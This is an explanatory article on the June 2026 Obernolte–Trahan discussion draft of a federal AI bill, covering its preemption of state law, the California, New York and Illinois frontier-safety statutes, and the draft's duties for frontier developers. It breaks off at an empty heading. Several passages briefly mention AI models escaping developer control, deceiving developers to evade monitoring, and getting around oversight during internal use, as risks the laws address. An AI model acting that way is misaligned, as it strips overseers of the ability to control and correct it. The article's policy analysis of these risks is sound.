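# The Great American AI Act: the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft of June 2026

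## The June 4 release and how to read a discussion draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a draft bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for public comment on June 4, 2026. Its best-known parts would place federal safety duties on the few companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models, and stop states for three years from regulating how anyone develops an AI model. Those parts take up less than a third of the draft's 269 pages. The rest deals with fraud, jobs, schools, cybersecurity and research.

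The June draft never had a bill number or any legal force. On July 23 the same members introduced a narrower bill that grew out of it, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The June text is still the fullest record of what they wanted Congress to do.

### The sponsors and their case

According to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), four colleagues joined Obernolte and Trahan, bringing the group to three members from each party. The four are Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California.

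A House bill normally has to get through a committee before the full House votes on it, and much AI and technology legislation goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin, and Peters sit on that committee, but Franklin and Subramanyam do not. Obernolte also sits on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that neither Obernolte nor Trahan holds a leadership post on Energy and Commerce. They therefore could not schedule a vote on their bill. Franklin said he was already seeking more funds for the government's AI testing center in the spending bills for fiscal 2027.

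The six differed in what they wanted from the draft. Houchin said a "patchwork" of fifty state laws would leave American companies behind China. Subramanyam stressed national security and workers. Peters called the text an encouraging first step and wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

Obernolte and Trahan argued for one national standard in a Bloomberg Law op-ed, which Bloomberg Government carried as *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work on frontier AI, but objected that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." They said a national standard would cover every American and spare developers from following dozens of legal regimes. They added that only a framework written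 by both parties would survive changes of Congress and administration. On jobs, they argued for measuring changes first, since the government cannot prepare workers for changes it does not track.

There are two arguments here for a national standard, and only one supports limiting state law. If the worry is that people in some states lack protection, a federal minimum would fix that and still let states go further. The other argument, that many different rules are costly for developers, does call for states to step back. Trahan took a more conditional position in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She would accept a limit on state law only alongside "the strongest possible federal standard"; without one, she said, such a limit is just a moratorium. She also said that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had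 "just demonstrated" AI's risks. The model's announcement in April, with what Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called unprecedented cyber capabilities, had shifted the policy debate in Washington.

### From a draft to a law

A discussion draft is bill text that its authors circulate for reaction before they introduce it. The first page of the June draft is already laid out like a House bill, including the line that Obernolte "introduced the following bill", but it leaves blanks for the bill number, the statement of purpose and the committee name.

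For a discussion draft to become law, a member first has to introduce it as a bill. The bill gets a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. A committee that wants to advance it holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. The full House votes next. The Senate has to pass identical text, and most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The bill then becomes law if the president signs it or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still pending then expires.

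The June draft would amend the criminal code, labor law and a cybersecurity statute. That breadth made the committee stage harder, because several committees besides Energy and Commerce could have claimed part of it. Axios, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), expected a difficult path through both chambers and noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

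Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer." Her release, which the local news site Inside Lowell ran as *Trahan, GOP Colleague Draft AI Framework Discussion*, included an email address for public comments. She told Hendrix that she hoped to hold roundtables on the feedback and wanted a coalition behind the bill before filing it. She set no firm deadline so that the process could stay open as long as comments kept arriving.

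Anyone reading the draft should keep the bill text separate from the two explanations Trahan's office published with it, because only the text could become law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the impression that a developer would have 24 hours to tell the federal testing center about an incident that puts lives at imminent risk. Under the text, the developer would report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours and to the center within 15 days. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into those the draft would "federalize" and those it would "preempt". Roll Call observed in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill itself draws no such distinction.

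The text contains some drafting errors. A section on job forecasts refers to workshop participants "under section 101", but section 101 lists definitions and the workshops are in section 241. The reference is probably left over from an earlier bill with different numbering. A passage on lawsuits against AI auditors would require the injured person to describe the "covered countermeasure" they received, a phrase from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and medicines in public health emergencies. Such errors are normal at this stage, but they are a reason not to read too much into a single odd word.

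### Four ideas the draft depends on

**Preemption** occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the U.S. Constitution, valid federal law overrides state rules that conflict with it. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all, as the June draft would for AI development. The draft softens this ban in the two ways drafters usually do, with a savings clause that lists the state laws that survive and a sunset that ends the ban on a set date unless Congress renews it.

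Under the draft, states would lose authority over the **development** of AI models but keep it over their **deployment**. Development is the work on a model before release, such as training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment is making it available for use. A state law on how companies must test a model before release would regulate development. A law on how companion chatbots treat their users would regulate deployment, and the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), expected laws of that kind to stand. Trahan said states would keep their authority where AI directly affects people, in decisions on housing, hiring, health care and credit. She conceded that a clear line between development and deployment is hard to write into a statute, and asked critics to show her where the wording failed.

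**Training compute** is the draft's measure of how big a model is. A model consists of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those weights again and again against a large body of data, and the compute is the total count of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The June draft sets its line for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. By the rule of thumb, a model with one trillion weights gets there after about 17 trillion tokens. A single chip that performed a quadrillion operations per second would need some 3,200 years for the job; 100,000 of them, working together without losses, would need under twelve days.

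Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it in advance and it tracks ability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that monitors the industry, calls compute a useful proxy for what a model can do because it is linked to benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, among the models known to exceed that threshold.

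Which models now exceed 10^26 can only be estimated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing power behind notable models at roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes just under two years, which would have carried the largest models past 10^26 by about 2025. The current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are therefore very probably over the threshold. Outsiders can seldom confirm this because, according to the same report, developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and datasets. Computing power also becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

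The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (**CAISI**) evaluates AI models that companies submit voluntarily. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. No statute establishes CAISI. The June draft would establish it in law, have it license private auditors, and authorize $100 million a year for it, up from its current $15 million. Authorization only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, as Trahan acknowledged.

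### What is in the four titles

Title I, on frontier AI governance, contains the developers' duties, the audits, whistleblower protections, CAISI's new mandate and the limit on state law. It also includes stiffer penalties for fraud committed with AI and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech. Title II, on the workforce, is almost as long. It would fund AI teaching and better data on jobs, and require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Title III would extend to 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and would support the people who maintain critical open-source software. Title IV covers test facilities, international technical standards and a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers.

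Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft does not address copyright in training data, discrimination by AI systems, or children's safety. Energy and Commerce was handling children's safety in other bills.

Much of the draft was not new. DLA Piper counted twelve earlier bipartisan bills whose text went into it, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act and the Liquid Cooling for AI Act. Obernolte had sponsored four of the twelve and Trahan none. Two came from Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. On April 27 the two men had introduced a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals, which Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership in AI* (2026). Lieu nevertheless came out against the June draft within hours, almost certainly because of provisions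 he had not written. The controversy was about Title I, but even there DLA Piper found that the safety provisions borrow heavily from the laws of California and New York and from an Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature, all of which the draft would have displaced.

### The exchange at the center

Under Title I, the largest developers would accept binding federal duties, and in return states would stay out of regulating AI development for three years. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and let licensed auditors check their work. They would not need permission to release a model, and, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, no federal agency could veto a release.

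The draft's main duties apply only to very large companies with very large models, while its limit on states covers the development of any AI model, whatever its size. For smaller developers, state rules on development would disappear and little would replace them. Trahan defended this as deliberate, because she wanted to put the burden where catastrophic risk arises and keep it off a two-person startup. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their plans and hire auditors, but the draft does not delay the limit on states.

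Unless Congress acted, the draft's limits on state powers, its federal duties on transparency and audits, and CAISI's new legal mandate would all expire three years after enactment. Trahan called the deadline a forcing function. She had in mind Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which Congress passed without requiring itself to revisit it.

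## State AI laws and failed federal preemption before June 2026

By the time Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Republicans in Washington had spent a year trying to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That autumn, Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, though he had no power to repeal them. Meanwhile, California and New York enacted safety laws for frontier models, and Illinois's legislature passed one six days before the draft came out.

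### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The moratorium began in the House as part of Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, whether those laws concerned how companies build AI or how people use it. It would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

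Republicans were moving the package through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not obviously do either. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the committee's June 5 text tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet networks. A state that regulated AI would lose access only to the new fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans still worried about popular internet grants and about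 losing AI laws that their own states valued.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of them. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a milder version that would have cut the period to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. She then backed out and joined Democrats on an amendment to delete the provision, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Her stated reason was that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections.

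The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's official log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote.

That margin overstates the hostility to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision he had championed, as MeriTalk noted, presumably because the deal was dead. Still, more than 260 state lawmakers had written to Congress against the moratorium, and News From The States (2025) reported that support among state and federal politicians had been falling since it was introduced.

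Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat and Blackburn's co-sponsor, objected, like Blackburn, to Congress clearing away state laws before it had anything to replace them with. "We can't just run over good state consumer protection laws," she said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, citing laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. In the same statement, she welcomed the chance to write a new federal framework.

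### The defense bill and the December executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with Trump's public support, looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this military policy bill every year, which makes it an attractive place to add measures that could not pass alone. Members of both parties resisted, as they had before. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text left it out. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote on the idea, so it is not known how many members supported it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the administration tried and failed to get preemption into two bills in 2025.

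Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one used federal agencies to put pressure on states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. Commerce was also to withhold some of BEAD's $42.5 billion from states that had such laws. This revived the threat to broadband money, which had lost the moratorium Republican support in the summer. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and asked White House advisers to draft legislation.

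The administration's campaign produced considerable conflict and little preemption. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the FCC's efforts. The same report says the campaign had "stalled in the courts" by June 2026, but it describes threats and objections rather than rulings.

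The request for legislation led to a White House framework in the spring of 2026. It recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, and favored existing agencies and industry-led standards. Because the framework was only a recommendation, it left state laws in place. New York's governor had signed a frontier AI law eight days after the order, and Illinois's governor signed one the following July.

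### The template California set

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws that the June draft borrows from. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois then adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", often word for word.

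All three laws draw the line for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, as the June draft does, and put the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do the harm in one of three ways:

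- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan, called a frontier AI framework. None of them sets a safety test that a model has to pass. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using a model internally. If the company doesn't follow its plan, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state attorney general can seek a penalty. Because the company chooses its own standard, the duty can change as methods improve, but the company can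 also limit its obligations by promising little.

Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and they also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. Much of this work happens before a model's release, so the June draft's ban on state regulation of development threatened all three laws.

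Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model under that heading if nobody was hurt. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

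| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
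| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, when an incident puts lives at imminent risk. For ordinary incident reports, the June draft adopted California's 15-day deadline rather than the 72 hours used by the other two states.

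### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, before California had acted. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul refused to sign it as it stood, objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed it on December 19, after legislators agreed to amend it.

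Hochul signed the RAISE Act amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one based on California's law. The law firm Wiley found in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the two laws use the same language for the framework requirement. There is a small difference, though, because New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The new article also drops the original ban on unreasonably risky releases.

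New York added some supervision. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's owners, including anyone holding at least 5 percent if the company is privately held. This is a filing requirement rather than a license, because the state does not judge the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. The state's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, can consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

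New York has been preparing to use the RAISE Act. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The same day, the governor's office announced a state center for independent testing of frontier systems (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

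### Illinois and the audit requirement

The Illinois House and Senate finished passing SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on May 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying at the ceremony that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation".

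Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but by the same account Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

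The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that it read them on site and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state.

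This audit covers compliance. An auditor would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised tests were any good. The June draft would have gone further by having auditors also judge whether a company's framework was adequate.

Illinois's requirements for incident reports, registration and model reports start on January 1, 2027, and its duty to publish a framework starts in 2028. The companies concerned already have to publish a framework under California's law, so the delay mostly affects the audit.

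The act also preempts local law. It makes regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so no city or county, including Chicago, could write a stricter rule.

Virginia recently passed a law on independent verification organizations, the kind of private auditor that the June draft would license. According to DLA Piper, the law places no duties on developers and only directs state officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effect it would have. So no state had yet run a system of licensed auditors when the June draft proposed a national one, and the closest model was an Illinois requirement more than eighteen months from taking effect.

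### How the failures shaped the June draft

Broadband Breakfast read the June draft as an attempt to make preemption politically workable by adding mandatory transparency and outside audits, and by limiting preemption to three years instead of ten. Comparing the draft with the moratorium supports this reading. The moratorium covered laws on how people use AI, including the deepfake and robocall laws that Cantwell wanted to save, while the June draft would leave regulation of use to the states. Cruz's text put broadband grants at risk, whereas the draft would displace state law directly, as an ordinary bill can.

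The federal duties were the largest change, and they addressed an objection that Blackburn and Cantwell had both raised. By insisting on a strong federal standard, Trahan made meeting that objection a condition of a deal.

In July 2025 no state had a frontier safety law, so almost any federal duty would have added protection. Eleven months later, a deal needed stronger federal rules, because a standard that required less than California, New York and Illinois would have reduced the protection people already had or were about to get. Zweifel-Keegan thought it was probably no coincidence that the draft came so soon after the Illinois vote. The draft adopted that state's audit requirement and made it twice-yearly.

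A federal law that matched the states' protections would not answer every objection. Analysts warned in April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast noted, that federal preemption could cap protections rather than set a minimum. New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits exist because each state was free to add to what California had done. A federal rule that forbids such additions, even a good one, prevents states from building on each other's laws while it is in force.

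It is also doubtful that the state laws formed much of a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as adding to an emerging one, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states as having created "essentially a national framework". The second reading fits the frontier safety statutes better. Their definitions are almost identical, and a company that reports within 72 hours and passes an Illinois audit will have met most of California's and New York's requirements, apart from separate filings. The sponsors' worry makes more sense as a prediction, because the next state to legislate doesn't have to copy the existing laws.

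The Illinois act also includes a way to avoid duplicate requirements without preemption. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal law whose requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits are substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that follows a designated law is treated as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. New York's version covers only incident reports and lets the regulator decide whether to designate a federal law. The June draft would probably not have qualified in Illinois, because it gives developers 15 days to report an incident that Illinois requires them to report within three.

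## What the draft requires of frontier developers

The June draft sets out the main duties of AI developers in two sections. Section 101 defines who has duties and which dangers count, and section 111 lists what developers must publish and report. The draft borrows from a California law but changes parts of it, and some of the changes make the federal version weaker.

### Which developers and models count

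Section 101 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is an adaptable, general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by shortening the first run and finishing the training later.

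A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or started training, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If that revenue was more than $500 million, the entity is a large frontier developer. The revenue can come from any business, so a big carmaker would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a frontier model.

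The $50 million floor was new. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. Under California's law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a frontier model has some basic duties, regardless of revenue.

The definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. California's definition covers companies under common control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The June draft mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would not make a large technology company an affiliate of a laboratory it owned directly, so only the laboratory's own revenue would count. A court might interpret the definition to include direct control, but the sponsors repeated the wording in July.

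### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The draft keeps the state laws' thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers the same three ways a model could cause such harm: helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control.

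Harms such as discrimination fall outside this definition, however widespread they are. So does any risk from lawful activity of the federal government.

The draft is broader than California's law in two respects. California's first route requires "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the draft covers any help that people could not get from public sources. The draft also omits California's condition that the harm arise from a single incident. A model that committed thousands of small frauds on its own could therefore reach the $1 billion threshold even if no single fraud came close.

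Like California's law, the draft leaves a significant gap for cyberattacks directed by humans. If a criminal uses a model to find a weakness in a hospital network and then directs it through the break-in, the second route would not apply because the model is under human oversight. The first route covers only four kinds of weapon, none of them digital, so it omits the cyber capabilities that had drawn attention to Anthropic's Mythos. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) later added cyber weapons to the first route.

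### When mitigation is "acceptable"

The draft does not demand that developers eliminate catastrophic risk. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

expected benefits > (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

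Each p is the probability of one kind of catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and each h is the harm that catastrophe would cause.

Whether a model passes a test of its benefits against its expected losses can depend on a probability that nobody can observe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the scale U.S. agencies use, that is $1 billion a year, and a model with benefits of $20 billion a year passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion a year and the same model fails.

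Some other industries set limits on risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a U.S. aviation standard that limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to at most one in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, they report, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. They consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. AI companies mostly avoid calculating risk and instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards, as a stand-in.

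In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) attempted the full calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the expected annual loss by combining the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They did this first without AI and then with AI of varying skill, using scores on two hacking tests as a guide. Nine security experts estimated the figures for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and language models in the role of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale.

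In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases, because attacks happen constantly and leave records. No such records exist for a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), many potential harms from frontier AI have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined, so analysts can't list all the events whose probabilities they would need. The companion paper to the cyber study, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), relies on expert judgment to estimate the harm a model might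 do from its capabilities, as the nuclear industry does for some estimates. An auditor applying the draft's test would also have to rely on expert judgment.

The test could still settle clear cases. A model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, has no safeguards and does little that existing models can't should fail on any reasonable estimate. There is also a case for counting benefits, since a rule based only on risk could block a model that would do far more good than harm.

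But the definition does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or compared with what. A developer could count the whole value of a new model or only what it adds to models already on the market, and the second figure might be a small fraction of the first. The test also compares totals, so a model with large enough benefits would pass without a cheap safeguard that would halve its risk. The older engineering principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which Ziosi and colleagues describe, would require that safeguard.

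Another problem with the test is that auditors must judge mitigation separately for each of the three routes. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 10 and each route carries a risk worth 4. The benefits exceed each risk alone, but not the total of 12. The definition refers to the model's overall level of catastrophic risk, which suggests that the benefits should be compared with the total, but the audit provisions suggest comparing them with each risk separately.

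Section 111 does not require developers to pass this test. The test matters only when licensed auditors assess a large developer, and each company applying for an auditor's license would propose its own method of measuring. The Commerce Department could reduce the differences between these methods by issuing rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, but the draft does not require it to address them.

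### The frontier AI framework

Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that applies to all its frontier models. Because section 111 expires after three years, the framework might be compulsory for only about two. It must explain how the developer:

1. incorporates national and international standards and recognized industry practices;
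2. identifies the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. assesses each model against those thresholds;
4. reviews the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
5. uses third parties to assess the risk of crossing the thresholds and the effectiveness of mitigation;
6. reviews and updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new public report;
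7. protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. makes sure, through internal governance, that it carries out the framework;
10. manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

California's list also has ten elements, but the draft splits California's item on thresholds in two and drops the next one, which concerns "applying mitigations" in response to the results of risk assessments. Mitigation still appears elsewhere in the draft's list and in its definition of a framework, so a company could hardly omit it. But the company would not have to explain which safeguards follow when a model crosses a threshold, so setting a threshold would commit it to little.

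The tenth element addresses the risks of using a model inside the company, which rules on product release would miss. Developers can use a new model for their own software and research before releasing it, sometimes with access to the systems that train and monitor other models. If the model evaded oversight there, it could do damage without ever being released. The fourth element also goes slightly further than California's law, because it covers any decision to use a model internally, while California's covers the decision to use one "extensively" inside the company.

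A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it decides whether the framework needs updating. If it makes a material modification, meaning a significant change in how it assesses, mitigates or manages risk, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore relax a safeguard and release a model under the looser rule before explaining the change.

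### Transparency reports, false statements and redactions

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The first six of the report's ten items are basic facts: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them. The other four cover the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the involvement of third parties, and any other steps it took under the framework.

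These last items are hard to reconcile with the two tiers, because only large developers must have a framework. A smaller frontier developer without a framework can truthfully report that it carried out no assessment under one. California's law avoids this confusion by requiring risk information only from large developers.

A developer must also produce a new report when it makes a substantial modification, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or assessing it. A model used only within the company therefore doesn't need a transparency report, however capable it is.

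Section 111 bars a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. The ban applies only to what the developer writes in a transparency report, not to the framework itself, a blog post or a chief executive's interview. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements is not limited to transparency reports.

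Other laws would cover some of what the draft leaves out. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is generally already a crime, and a company that misleads its investors may be liable for securities fraud. Failing to follow the framework would also violate section 111, whatever the company said about it. The gap is mainly in what developers tell the public, and the FRONTIER Act did not close it.

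Developers may redact anything they publish under section 111 to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. California allows only redactions that are "necessary" for these purposes, a word the draft leaves out. No official has to approve a redaction, although the Commerce Department could set standards for the justifications, and licensed auditors would see the full documents of large developers.

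### Reporting incidents and internal risks

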